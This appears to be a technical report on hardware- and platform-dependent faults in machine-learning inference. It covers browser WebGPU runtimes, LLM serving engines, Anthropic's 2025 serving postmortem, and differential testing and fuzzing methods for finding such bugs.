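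### Language models in the browser

During LlamaWeb's development, some models, including Qwen2.5, produced incoherent text on one family of chips, Apple's M-series graphics processors. The code kept the running totals of its matrix multiplications in 16-bit numbers. In the float16 format, neighbouring numbers just above 2,048 are 2 apart, so a total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048. Levine and colleagues switched to 32-bit totals for this calculation, but they do not claim to have solved the general problem of how WebGPU programs should handle differences in precision.

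They also compare each operator's output on the graphics processor with a reference calculation on the CPU. The test measures the squared differences relative to the squared size of the reference values:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_i (y'_i-y_i)^2}{\sum_i y_i^2}$$

The usual limit is 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.03%. Some devices, such as NVIDIA's Tesla T4, exceeded it because they rounded differently when converting 32-bit numbers to 16-bit ones. Levine and colleagues therefore raised the limit to 10⁻⁶ for operators on 16-bit data, which allows a difference of about 0.1%. This is a sensible response to harmless rounding, but it also means that a small defect on another chip could cause a difference about three times as large as before without being detected.

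In LlamaWeb's largest experiment, Levine and colleagues measured the speed of 10 models on 16 devices from 8 vendors. The 481 benchmark runs show that a model loaded and produced tokens, but not that the tokens matched those of the reference implementation. Tests outside the browser can't fully fill this gap, because the native version of LlamaWeb can use special matrix hardware that stable browser releases do not yet make available, so a visitor's browser would run different code for the same multiplication.

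The memory comparison revealed apparent platform-dependent faults in two other browser libraries. With the same Llama model on an Apple M4 Pro computer, Transformers.js used more and more memory in Safari until the browser closed the tab at about 10 GB, but its memory use did not grow this way in Chrome. WebLLM's memory use also climbed to around 10 GB in Chrome on Windows, but not in Chrome on Linux with the same model of NVIDIA chip. Levine and colleagues suspect a memory leak in both cases, though the defect could be in the library, the browser's WebGPU code or the way they interact.

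Some platforms cannot run a model at all. Maczan (2026), in *Characterizing WebGPU Dispatch Overhead for LLM Inference Across Four GPU Vendors*, ran WebLLM in browsers on Windows and macOS, but it failed on Linux because of an incompatibility in WebLLM's graphics programs. On iPhones, Safari allows each tab less than 500 MB of memory, so even a small language model may not fit. This limit is deliberate, and a company can plan for it by offering a smaller model, which then needs its own accuracy measurements.

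Most of the other 2026 results concern only speed. On average across four chips, LlamaWeb generates text 54% faster than WebLLM and 69% faster than Transformers.js. Browsers add checks that stop a WebGPU program from reading outside its memory or dividing by zero, and on one NVIDIA chip the checks slowed prompt processing by up to 42%.

The gap between browsers can be far larger. On an Apple M3, the same Llama model produced about 52 tokens a second in Chrome and about 1 in Firefox. Maczan's measurements suggest that Firefox is slow because of the time it takes to send work to the graphics processor. A language model sends hundreds of small jobs for every token, and each took about 1,040 microseconds to send in Firefox, compared with 24 to 71 in other WebGPU implementations on Vulkan and Metal. Maczan's version of a small Qwen model needs 564 jobs per token. At Firefox's rate, sending them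 would take 0.59 seconds, limiting the model to fewer than two tokens a second however fast the chip is. Maczan suspects that Firefox limits the rate on purpose but did not check its source code.

Levine and colleagues left Firefox out of their evaluation because it was so slow. Slowness isn't evidence that its answers are incorrect, but a company whose visitors use Firefox would have to check those answers itself.

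## What goes wrong in the engines that run language models?

A language model only turns a list of whole numbers into a score for every token that could come next. The inference engine handles everything else between a typed question and a reply, usually for many users at once. Much of that work affects which words appear in the reply, so a fault in it can spoil the reply even if every weight in the model is correct.

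### From a prompt to a reply

The engine first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a number for each one. This step, tokenization, has to work the same way as it did in training. Liu and colleagues cite an early llama.cpp fault that split strings such as "china" incorrectly. *Ekka* describes a fault in vLLM that left out the marker that opens a text, after which Google's Gemma 3 model scored worse on maths problems. A wrong list of tokens is still a valid input, so the model processes it without reporting an error.

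To choose each new token, the model needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The engine stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, this reduces the number of tokens the model processes from 624,750 to 1,499. Engines also move and reuse cached entries to save memory and time, which creates more opportunities for error. In one fault, llama.cpp shifted the entries incorrectly.

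Batching adds another complication because the engine handles several requests at once. A language model service keeps caches and queues while it works, whereas many ordinary web services treat each request separately (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Microservices*). In llama.cpp, one method of choosing tokens kept a running value in a variable that all workers shared, so requests could interfere with each other.

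Choosing the next token is called sampling, and the engine usually does it by drawing at random according to the model's probabilities. Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, describe a test in which only one token had a probability above zero. The sampling code in FlashInfer, a library that vLLM and SGLang use, should always have returned that token. Sometimes it returned a number that did not correspond to any token, because it used the same memory for an operation's input and output.

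The engine also needs kernels, the small programs that execute operators on a particular kind of chip. Llama.cpp's developers write theirs by hand for each backend. In Liu and colleagues' data, 16% of llama.cpp's bugs were in operators. vLLM takes many of its kernels from separate libraries. Which kernel runs depends on the GPU, the version of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs), the number format and the shape of the data.

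Some kernels fail only for large inputs. One in the xFormers library stored a count in a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. When the count was higher, the kernel returned NaN ("not a number") values, and an image program that used it could produce black pictures. Other faults appear only when the engine splits a model across several GPUs. A developer with a single GPU could not have seen 4 of the 17 errors in *Ekka*'s test set for this reason.

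### What the 929 engine bugs had in common

Liu and colleagues found 1,053 root causes for their 929 bugs because some bugs had more than one, so the percentages in this table are shares of causes. The last three columns count symptoms and leave out failed features, slow performance and hangs.

| Root cause | Cases | Share | Crash | Unexpected output | Silent error |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
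| Functionality | 432 | 41% | 245 | 88 | 8 |
| Environment | 301 | 29% | 237 | 15 | 0 |
| Configuration | 242 | 23% | 153 | 26 | 4 |
| Input and output | 41 | 4% | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Resources | 37 | 4% | 22 | 3 | 1 |

Functionality means the engine's own calculations and logic. In one example, vLLM's code encoded each token's position incorrectly, and its replies differed from the original model's.

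The 301 environment cases fall into three groups:

- 138 were errors in the support for a particular backend. For instance, an operation that copied memory in llama.cpp crashed on Apple's Metal interface.
- 98 were incompatible versions. MLC-LLM, which compiles models with TVM, failed when the installed version of TVM had a different interface from the one it expected.
- 65 were problems with other software that the engine needs, such as a library missing from vLLM's ready-made installation package.

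Only the 138 backend cases, or 13% of all causes, clearly count as platform-dependent faults. A library missing from an installation package, for example, affects everyone who uses that package, whatever chip they have.

Which part breaks most often depends on how the engine works. TensorRT-LLM requires developers to choose many settings during conversion that other engines leave until later, and its conversion tools account for 54% of its bugs. In vLLM, which directly loads models in a common format, the model loader accounts for the largest share of bugs, at 21%.

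Liu and colleagues also report that symptoms are distributed very similarly across the engines, with correlations above 0.9. This is weaker evidence of common patterns than it seems, because crashes make up 65% of all symptoms, and a category that large would produce high correlations almost by itself.

### Are environment faults mostly loud?

In the table, environment causes seem more likely than functionality causes to stop the engine and less likely to produce unexpected outputs. Counting hangs, about 83% of the symptoms from environment causes involved an engine that stopped working, compared with 59% for functionality. Unexpected outputs made up 5% of the symptoms from environment causes and 20% of those from functionality.

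A program usually can't continue if it calls a function that no longer exists or needs an instruction that the chip lacks. In one of Gao and colleagues' cases, a user successfully installed a quantization library on an NVIDIA V100 but got an error at the first 8-bit matrix multiplication, because the V100 lacks the circuits that the kernel for that operation needs.

The zero in the last column does not rule out silent faults from environment causes. Liu and colleagues use "silent error" for hidden defects that the engine failed to detect, and 8 of their 12 examples were conversion tools that wrote a bad model file without a warning. They count a wrong reply as an unexpected output, even if it came with no error message, so the 15 unexpected outputs from environment causes may include silent faults.

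Liu and colleagues also place some platform-dependent faults in other categories. In llama.cpp's OpenCL code, a developer had used the wrong dimension of a tensor. They classified this as a functionality fault, although users of other backends would never have run that code. Some of the 88 unexpected outputs from functionality causes could also be platform-dependent, but the published counts don't show how many.

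Some silent errors depend on hardware. *Ekka* analyses 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang and attributes 24.5% to kernels and 19.4% to numerical precision. Its developers looked for cases to reproduce among the 36 errors that came from kernels or from the engines' implementations of particular models. They had to exclude five that required NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and two that required ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. At least 7 of the 36 (19%) therefore seem to have been tied to particular hardware.

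Kernel libraries have a similar mix of obvious and silent faults. Gao and colleagues studied 300 resolved issues from seven libraries, and in 155 the software failed to install, load or build. Of the other 145, 53 (37%) produced wrong results. For comparison, *Plumbline* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Junjie Chen and colleagues in which 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in deep learning frameworks gave wrong results without a crash.

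Incompatible software or hardware caused a third of the issues that Gao and colleagues studied, close to the 29% that environment problems caused in engines. *Plumbline* also mentions a 2020 study by Ru Zhang and colleagues of 400 failed programs on a Microsoft platform, in which differences between the developer's environment and the platform caused 35% of the failures. The three studies define their categories differently, so the similar percentages may be partly a coincidence, but environment problems were common in all of them.

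The selection rules probably excluded some quiet faults, as in the phone and browser studies. Gao and colleagues replaced any report that contained only symptoms or competing explanations, and Liu and colleagues removed reports without informative comments.

So faults that researchers label as incompatibilities are mostly loud. For platform-dependent faults in general, nobody has a reliable figure.

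### Five signs of bad output

A language model can answer most questions in many acceptable ways, so a tester can't just check a reply against one correct answer. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at what had made users think something was wrong. They found 102 bugs that produced unexpected text and sorted them by five such signs.

| Sign | Bugs |
| --- | ---: |
| Garbled characters | 37 |
| Meaningless text | 20 |
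| Different output in another set-up, with randomness turned off | 17 |
| Reply far too short, too long or endless | 15 |
| The same string over and over | 13 |

The researchers tested llama.cpp under many combinations of settings, looking for these signs and for crashes. Its developers confirmed and fixed two bugs, one of which caused replies of the wrong length.

Users can recognize four of the signs, which cover 85 of the 102 bugs, by reading the reply. Only the 17 inconsistent outputs require a comparison. This imbalance probably comes from relying on user reports.

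Such a list can miss faults like the one that affected Gemma 3 in vLLM. Some of Gemma 3's layers should take only nearby tokens into account, but vLLM applied this limit to every layer. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by nearly 30% without any error or warning. In one question about a food order, the reference implementation added $15, $3 and $2, while vLLM listed the same amounts correctly but then added $15, $15 and $15. According to *Ekka*, developers spent months on wrong explanations.

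Lower benchmark scores were the most common symptom in *Ekka*'s collection, at 43.8%. That share would be lower in an ordinary sample of bugs, because the researchers searched for reports with words such as "accuracy".

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in a commercial service in unusual detail. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims to provide the same quality on all of them. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's replies worse.

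| Fault | Where | Models | Start | Fix or rollback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | Anthropic's own service, Amazon's and Google's clouds | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | TPUs, Anthropic's own service only | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | By 2 September |
| Top-k miscompilation | TPUs, Anthropic's own service only | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | From 4 September |

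The routing error, which was not a hardware fault, sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Some people fared much worse than these averages suggest, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of affected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic doesn't explain why the long-prompt servers gave worse replies to short prompts, so it is unclear whether their engine had a defect or just unsuitable settings.

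A misconfiguration on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, and a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic's first notice, quoted by Willison, mentioned 56.5 hours of degraded replies from Opus 4.1 and the same problem in Opus 4. The later postmortem shows that the problem also affected Sonnet 4, for several days longer.

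### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault traces back to December 2024. Claude's sampling code normally ranks the possible tokens and keeps just enough of the most probable ones to reach a total probability of, for example, 99%. Anthropic discovered that on TPUs the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the engine should always choose that token. The engineers added a workaround.

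The cause was a mismatch between two number formats. The model calculated its probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's processor natively uses 32-bit numbers, so Google's compiler, XLA, converted some of the steps to 32 bits to save time. In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.5012, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.5. One step finds the highest probability using 32 bits and gets 0.5012. Another step keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that high, but it uses the bfloat16 value for the top token. Since 0.5 is less than 0.5012, it discards the token.

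The extra precision did harm only because some steps had it and others did not, so using either format throughout would have avoided the problem. XLA has a setting, on by default, that permits extra precision, so this was not a compiler bug.

In August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the code used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most probable tokens. This operation may make mistakes about the least probable candidates, but it should not lose the best one. After XLA compiled it for TPUs, it sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

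Losing the top token can change a reply a great deal. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2.5% and 0.5%. If the engine loses the first and rescales the others to add up to 100%, the chance of choosing the second rises from 7% to 70%.

The bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It rolled back the change on Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. The engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change as a precaution. They then switched to exact top-k, which was no longer much slower, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

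Anthropic dates the new sampling code to 25 August in one passage and 26 August in another. The later date is more likely, because Anthropic's timeline includes separate deployments on those two days and the corrupted output began on the 25th. The problem with Haiku 3.5 also started on 26 August, according to the company's status page, quoted by Willison (2025).

### Why the evaluations missed the damage

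Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, then tries it on a small group. The evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

One likely reason is that faults that affect few requests barely change an average score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. The standard error of that score is about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong servers and every one of those replies was wrong, the score would fall by only 0.64 points. If 16% went to the wrong servers and accuracy on those questions dropped from 80% to 70%, the score would still fall by only 1.6 points.

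Anthropic also says that Claude often reaches a good answer despite an isolated mistake. aaaab3n's blog post *KV Cache is More Robust Than You Think in Large Language Models* describes a more extreme case, in which a bug scrambled a model's key-value cache but the model still reached 75% accuracy on an evaluation. The account is unreviewed and covers only one case, but it fits Anthropic's explanation.

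The routing error was also hard for tests to catch, because an evaluation can reveal it only if its questions pass through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

User complaints were therefore important but confusing, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms and many users saw no problem. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not sent in as feedback.

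Some outsiders thought Anthropic relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment by Mike Hearn, who pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results instead of checking them automatically. Testing the sampling code against known correct answers might well have found the bug earlier, but only with the right batch size and surrounding operations, so a single small test could easily have passed.

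### Incidents in 2026

Anthropic had similar trouble again in the spring of 2026, when users complained for about two months that Claude Code had become worse. Willison (2026) reports that the cause was three faults in the harness, the program that manages the conversation with the model, and not in the models themselves. One change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the harness kept deleting it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

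Anthropic's tests missed the caching fault for reasons related to those that hide platform-dependent faults, although no one has reported that this fault depended on the platform. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were using different builds from the public, and the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle. A separate change to the model's instructions lowered quality by 3%, which was too little for the evaluations to detect, although Anthropic had promised more sensitive ones seven months earlier.

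Other developers seem to have published few comparable accounts. One, from LiteLLM (2026), describes a fault in its software, which passes requests to different model providers. The fault affected one of the routes to Amazon's Bedrock service. Providers can reuse earlier work if the start of a conversation stays the same, but about once every three turns, LiteLLM's software moved certain instructions from the middle of the conversation. The provider then had to store the conversation again, which raised customers' costs.

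A customer found the fault on 8 July, although it had no reported effect on the quality of replies. LiteLLM reproduced it that day and released a fix two days later. The fix had to depend on both the route and the model, because the instructions still needed moving for some older Claude models but not for newer ones.

Questions from developers suggest that moving a model between platforms remains difficult. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* covers 38,742 reports from frameworks and language model tools from January 2023 to April 2025. Of the 542 reports that were users' questions, 148 (27%) were about deployment across platforms. This percentage applies only to questions, which were far fewer than the 25,709 bug reports.

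### A language model in a phone game

*Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes five days of work on an Android word game that runs a small language model on the phone. At first, the model was meant to generate whole puzzles, including the word, its category, its difficulty and five hints. By the end, it wrote only three short hints for a word from a prepared list, and the app had ready-made hints in case the model failed.

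Most of the failures were not platform-dependent. The models didn't keep to the required number of letters, or wrapped their output in formatting that the app couldn't read, and they might have done the same on a server. Oliveira also noticed that the hints got worse after about three rounds in a session. He attributes this to the key-value cache filling up, and he solved it by starting new sessions. He doesn't establish whether the engine handled the full cache incorrectly or the small model performed worse in a longer conversation. Running the same long session through a reference implementation would help distinguish between the two explanations.

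The documentation for MLC-LLM, one of these engines, warns of a platform-dependent fault. On phones with Adreno graphics processors, one way of arranging the weights freezes the whole screen for 20 to 50 seconds at the first prompt, while another arrangement avoids the problem. The documentation also says that MLC-LLM does not support Android emulators, which imitate a phone on a developer's computer, so a developer needs a real phone with an Adreno chip to find out whether an app has this fault.

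## How are these faults found before and after release?

For most inputs, nobody knows exactly which numbers a model should produce, so testers usually rely on differential testing. They run the same model on the same input on two platforms and look for differences too large for rounding to explain. This finds many faults before release, but developers can't test every phone and browser, so some checks have to run on users' own devices.

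### Finding the layer where the error starts

A differential test goes roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference implementation and on the platform under test, and save the output of every layer.
2. Compare the final outputs. If they agree within the tolerance, move on to another input.
3. If they disagree, go through the layers in order and find the first one whose outputs differ by more than the tolerance.
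4. Run that layer alone on both platforms with the same saved input. If the difference remains, the fault is probably there. If it disappears, the layer was only magnifying a smaller error from earlier in the model.
5. Remove everything that the fault does not need, until the case is small enough for a bug report.

Suppose the computer above the conveyor belt runs a model with five layers, and the tolerance for each layer is 0.0001. The differences in this table are invented.

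| Layer | Average difference from the server | Rate of change |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| 1. Convolution | 0.000002 | 20 |
| 2. Normalization | 0.000003 | 0.5 |
| 3. Convolution | 0.003 | 967 |
| 4. Pooling | 0.0045 | 0.5 |
| 5. Classifier | 0.018 | 3 |

The last layer has the largest difference, but layer 3 is the first to exceed the tolerance. The rate of change in the right-hand column makes this clearer. It comes from Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019), in *CRADLE*, who define it as

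$$R = \frac{\delta - \delta_{\text{pre}}}{\delta_{\text{pre}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here δ is the average difference in the layer's output, δ_pre is the largest such difference among its inputs, and ε is 0.0000001, which prevents division by zero. (The value of 20 for layer 1 is mostly an effect of ε, because both platforms start from an identical picture.)

The tester now gives both platforms the saved output of layer 2 and runs only layer 3. If the results still differ by about 0.003, the tester can remove the other four layers. The tester then tries a smaller picture and fewer filters, keeping each change only if the difference remains. The final test case may be a single convolution on a few numbers, which the backend's developers can run quickly.

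Real platforms often don't have matching layers. A runtime that has fused layers 2 and 3 produces no separate output for layer 2, and switching off fusion may make the fault disappear. Language model engines differ even more from their reference implementations. vLLM calculates three inputs to attention in one step, while the usual reference takes three. *Ekka* uses a language model to match up such parts and to write code that arranges their outputs the same way.

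*Ekka* also replaces the fixed tolerance with a ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\lVert \text{engine, low precision} - \text{reference, full precision} \rVert}{\lVert \text{reference, low precision} - \text{reference, full precision} \rVert + \varepsilon}$$

Suppose that lowering the precision changes the reference's output by 0.02. An engine output that differs from the reference by 0.03 has a ratio of about 1.5, which rounding could explain, but one that differs by 0.4 has a ratio of 20. The tool reports the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. On a set of known errors, its first choice was the right component about 80% of the time, and each case cost roughly $30. It also diagnosed four new silent errors, which the engines' developers confirmed.

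### From CRADLE to the tools of 2026

Pham and colleagues were among the first to use this method on deep learning libraries. They used Keras, a library that could run the same model on TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK or Theano. They ran 30 trained models on 11 datasets and found 12 bugs that Keras's own tests had not detected.

One bug was in CNTK's batch normalization, which should divide by √(*v* + ε) but divided by √*v* + ε. With ε = 0.001 and a variance *v* of 1, the two divisors are almost equal. With a variance of 0, they are 0.032 and 0.001, so the results differ by a factor of about 32. The bug gave one classifier inconsistent results for 580 of 5,000 pictures, including a petri dish that was classified as an analog clock. A dog classifier affected by the same bug had the same accuracy, 29.9%, on both TensorFlow and CNTK, so comparing accuracy would have missed the bug.

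Existing models mostly use familiar combinations of operators, so later tools altered these models or generated new ones, an approach called fuzzing. *NNSmith* builds random models and uses a constraint solver to ensure that each operator's output fits the next one's input. It also has to avoid infinities and NaN values, on which two correct platforms may disagree. These values appeared in 56.8% of its 20-operator models with PyTorch's default weights. *NNSmith* therefore adjusts the weights and inputs so that every step gives a finite number, which works for 98% of models.

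Other tools test one library function at a time. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) explains that this lets them vary the function's arguments systematically, but that whole models are better for testing how operators interact. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) compares the outputs of CPUs and GPUs. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) uses language models for fuzzing. The bugs it found include a faulty fusion in PyTorch's compiler, which developers gave the highest priority.

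The widest hardware comparison is by Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. They spliced pieces of about 4,000 real models into 100,000 new ones and ran them on accelerators from NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Huawei and on an Apple Mac. The runs took 277 to 412 hours per platform. Of the 87,840 models that ran on all five, AMD's outputs differed from NVIDIA's for 0.2%, Intel's for 0.4%, Huawei's for 5.1% and Apple's for 14.1%. The models were random combinations, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary classifier would go wrong, but some of the causes could affect ordinary models. On the Mac, for instance, adding more than about 65,000 elements of padding to a list overwrote some of its values.

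| Work | What it tested | Faults reported | Developers' response |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- |
| Pham and colleagues, 2019 | Keras with three backends | 12 | 9 fixed |
| *NNSmith*, 2022 | TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT, PyTorch | 72 | 58 confirmed, 51 of them fixed |
| *May the Feedback Be with You!*, 2025 | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 104 | 93 confirmed, 53 of them fixed |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | PyTorch on five accelerators | 39 | None reported |
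| *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning*, 2026 | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 26 | 18 confirmed |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, 2026 | TVM, PyTorch, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 19 confirmed, 7 of them fixed |

The total of 39 for Wen and colleagues combines 7 flaws in PyTorch with the 32 platform issues they list, although their abstract gives 40 platform issues. The totals in the table aren't a fair way to rank the tools, because the tools tested different software for different lengths of time, and later tools had to find bugs that earlier ones had missed.

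Reported faults need confirmation because even experts can mistake rounding for a defect. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* includes a bug report that developers rejected because two numerical libraries rounded differently. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) reports 31 previously unknown silent bugs. It also describes one case that developers first marked as high priority but, after several rounds of discussion, attributed to acceptable numerical differences. Even a confirmed bug may occur only with a combination of operators that no real model contains.

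### Faults that a comparison misses

Comparing outputs from two platforms can miss a defect they share, because their outputs agree. Even platforms from rival companies can share code. In Wen and colleagues' tests, NVIDIA and AMD used the same code generator, and the same mistake in the generated code stopped three models from compiling on each platform. If the mistake had produced a wrong number instead, comparing the two compiled versions would not have revealed it.

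Adding a third platform helps only if it is independent of the other two. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) uses a majority vote to identify the faulty framework, so if two out of three share a defect, the method flags the correct one. Testers can partly avoid this problem by checking a mathematical rule on a single platform. For example, doubling the input to a convolution that adds no constant should double its output.

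A wide tolerance can also hide a defect. The voting tool uses a fixed limit of 0.15 for its measure of inconsistency, so it misses any defect with a smaller effect. If a developer applied the same limit to probabilities, a fall from 0.52 to 0.40 would pass, even though it could change the chosen label.

A test also has to trigger the fault. The padding fault on the Mac, for example, appears only above a certain size. Wen and colleagues' models covered 397 of PyTorch's 488 operators, and the team used the newest hardware and software, and no phones. Inadequate test cases are also a problem for language model engines. According to a study cited by Scheinert and colleagues, existing tests had missed most of the bugs in vLLM and Transformers, a widely used model library.

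A compiler fault sometimes leaves a model's outputs looking normal. In *Finding Compiler-Platform Interaction Bugs in Deep Learning Pipelines via Cross-Layer Constraints*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults by adding checks between the steps of compilation. GeneSys, a research compiler for specialized chips, accepted 691 of the 2,166 models it should have rejected because their arrays were too large for the chip's memory. It accepted them because it calculated array sizes with 32-bit whole numbers, which wrap around when a value is too large. A size of 4,294,967,396, for example, becomes 100, which fits in memory.

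The 2,034 cases in that work are test models, and they fall into only three types of bug. About half (1,012) are models that TVM and ONNX-MLIR, another compiler, accepted even though they were too large for the target hardware, because neither compiler checks for this by default. Qiu, Wang and colleagues think the compiler should make this check, but compiler developers could reasonably leave it to the runtime.

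### How many configurations would a developer have to test?

Suppose the Android app has to work on 20 phone models with four system versions, three backends and three numerical precisions. That makes

$$20 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 720$$

configurations, which is too many for most companies to test by hand before every release. If a fault affects 1% of configurations and is visible whenever the developer tests one of them, the chance of missing it in *n* independent random draws is 0.99ⁿ. To reduce this to 5%, the developer needs

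$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

and therefore 299 tests. Never testing the same configuration twice would lower the number to 250, if 7 of the 720 configurations are faulty.

Many faults appear only with some inputs. If a fault is present in 1% of configurations and changes the model's answer for 1% of pictures, a test that picks a configuration and a picture at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it. The developer would need 29,956 such tests for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

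Li, Zhang and colleagues do a similar calculation for inputs on a single platform in *ProCerDCL* (2026). They point out that if 1% of inputs trigger a fault, 100 random inputs will all pass 37% of the time. Their method keeps drawing inputs until it can show, with a stated risk of error, that the rate of changed answers is below a chosen limit or clearly above it. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it accepted 817 of 840 combinations of a starting input and a compiler backend, rejected 4 and reached no conclusion on 19. Each result covers only small random changes to one starting input, so it doesn't show how the model behaves on users' pictures or other devices.

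The figure of 299 also holds only if the draws are independent, but faults usually cluster by chip or driver. Suppose a faulty driver on one phone model affects one backend at two precisions, on every system version. That makes 8 faulty configurations, or 1.1% of the 720. A developer who buys 10 of the 20 phone models and tests all 36 configurations on each will run 360 tests, well over 299. But there is a 50% chance that the faulty model is not among the 10, and then all 360 tests will pass. The developer would need 19 models for a 95% chance of including the faulty one.

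If the developer can get all 20 phones, choosing tests deliberately works much better than sampling them at random. A well-chosen set of 80 tests can cover every pair of settings, including each phone with each system version, backend and precision. These tests are certain to reach any fault that depends on just two settings, such as one phone model and one backend. They can still miss a fault that depends on three or more, and customers' phones will include models outside the 20.

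### Checks on users' devices

An app installed on a phone can test the exact combination of chip, driver and runtime it will use. Researchers seem to have published much less about these checks than about fuzzing, so the argument for them is based more on known faults than on measured results.

When the app first starts, it can load each backend and run every type of operator in the model on a small array. This should catch missing operators, failed drivers and crashes, and it sends no data anywhere. The test briefly delays startup and may crash the app if a driver is faulty, so the app should record each backend before trying it and skip that backend next time if it caused a crash. Tests on small arrays won't reveal faults like the one in the Mac's padding operator.

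Known-answer inputs test the whole model. The developer includes some pictures in the app, perhaps 20, with the scores the reference implementation gave them, and the app checks that its scores are close enough. For ResNet-18, 20 uncompressed pictures take up about 3 MB. They should pass through the app's preparation code so that the test also covers mixed-up colours and wrong scaling. The results can stay on the phone, so the test poses little risk to privacy.

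*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) supports the need for stored answers. In its experiment, researchers disturbed a small accelerator with electromagnetic pulses while it ran an image classifier. Some pulses made the accelerator hang. Others changed the result, and the computer that received it could not detect the change without an outside reference. A stored answer for one picture can reveal a lasting fault, but not a momentary fault that affects a different picture.

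A test with twenty pictures will detect a fault that affects every input, but it has only an 18% chance of detecting one that affects 1% of inputs. Comparing scores instead of labels makes detection more likely, because a fault may shift many scores without changing the top label. The app should also repeat the test whenever the operating system, driver, runtime or model changes, because an earlier pass may no longer hold.

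In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. This limits the harm from a fault and tests the version on devices the company doesn't own, but most users have to wait for the update. If 2,000 people get the new version and a fault affects 1% of their devices, about 20 will have it. If the fault causes crashes, 20 automatic reports would stand out, but a silent fault would probably produce no reports, because few users notice such faults and fewer still report them. Anthropic also tried its changes on a small group and still missed the faults of 2025. To catch silent faults, the early users' devices need to run known-answer tests and send back the results.

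After the rollout, the app can keep checking for faults by counting NaN values, detecting when every picture has received the same label, and measuring how long each picture takes. A sudden slowdown may mean that the work has moved to the CPU, since Wen and colleagues found operators that fell back to it without warning. Uploading only these measurements exposes little private information, but they won't reveal a wrong answer that is plausible.

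To find such a fault, the app could occasionally run the same picture on both the GPU and the CPU and compare the scores, without the picture leaving the phone. If the CPU takes five times as long as the GPU and the app does this for one picture in 100, the check adds about 5% to computing time. The two backends share a model file and preparation code, so this comparison could miss faults in those shared parts. Sending pictures to the reference implementation would be a stronger test, but it would need the user's consent. There seems to be no figure for phones comparable to Microsoft's detection rate for server incidents.

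When the developer knows that a driver is faulty, the app can download a blocklist and avoid the affected backend. This can work, since changing the backend resolved some of the browser faults that Quan and colleagues collected. Using a blocklist takes almost no time, but it can't protect the first users to encounter a fault, and an outdated list may slow down phones whose drivers have since been repaired. The app should compare the phone's driver with the list on the phone, because detailed hardware descriptions can help a company identify individual users.

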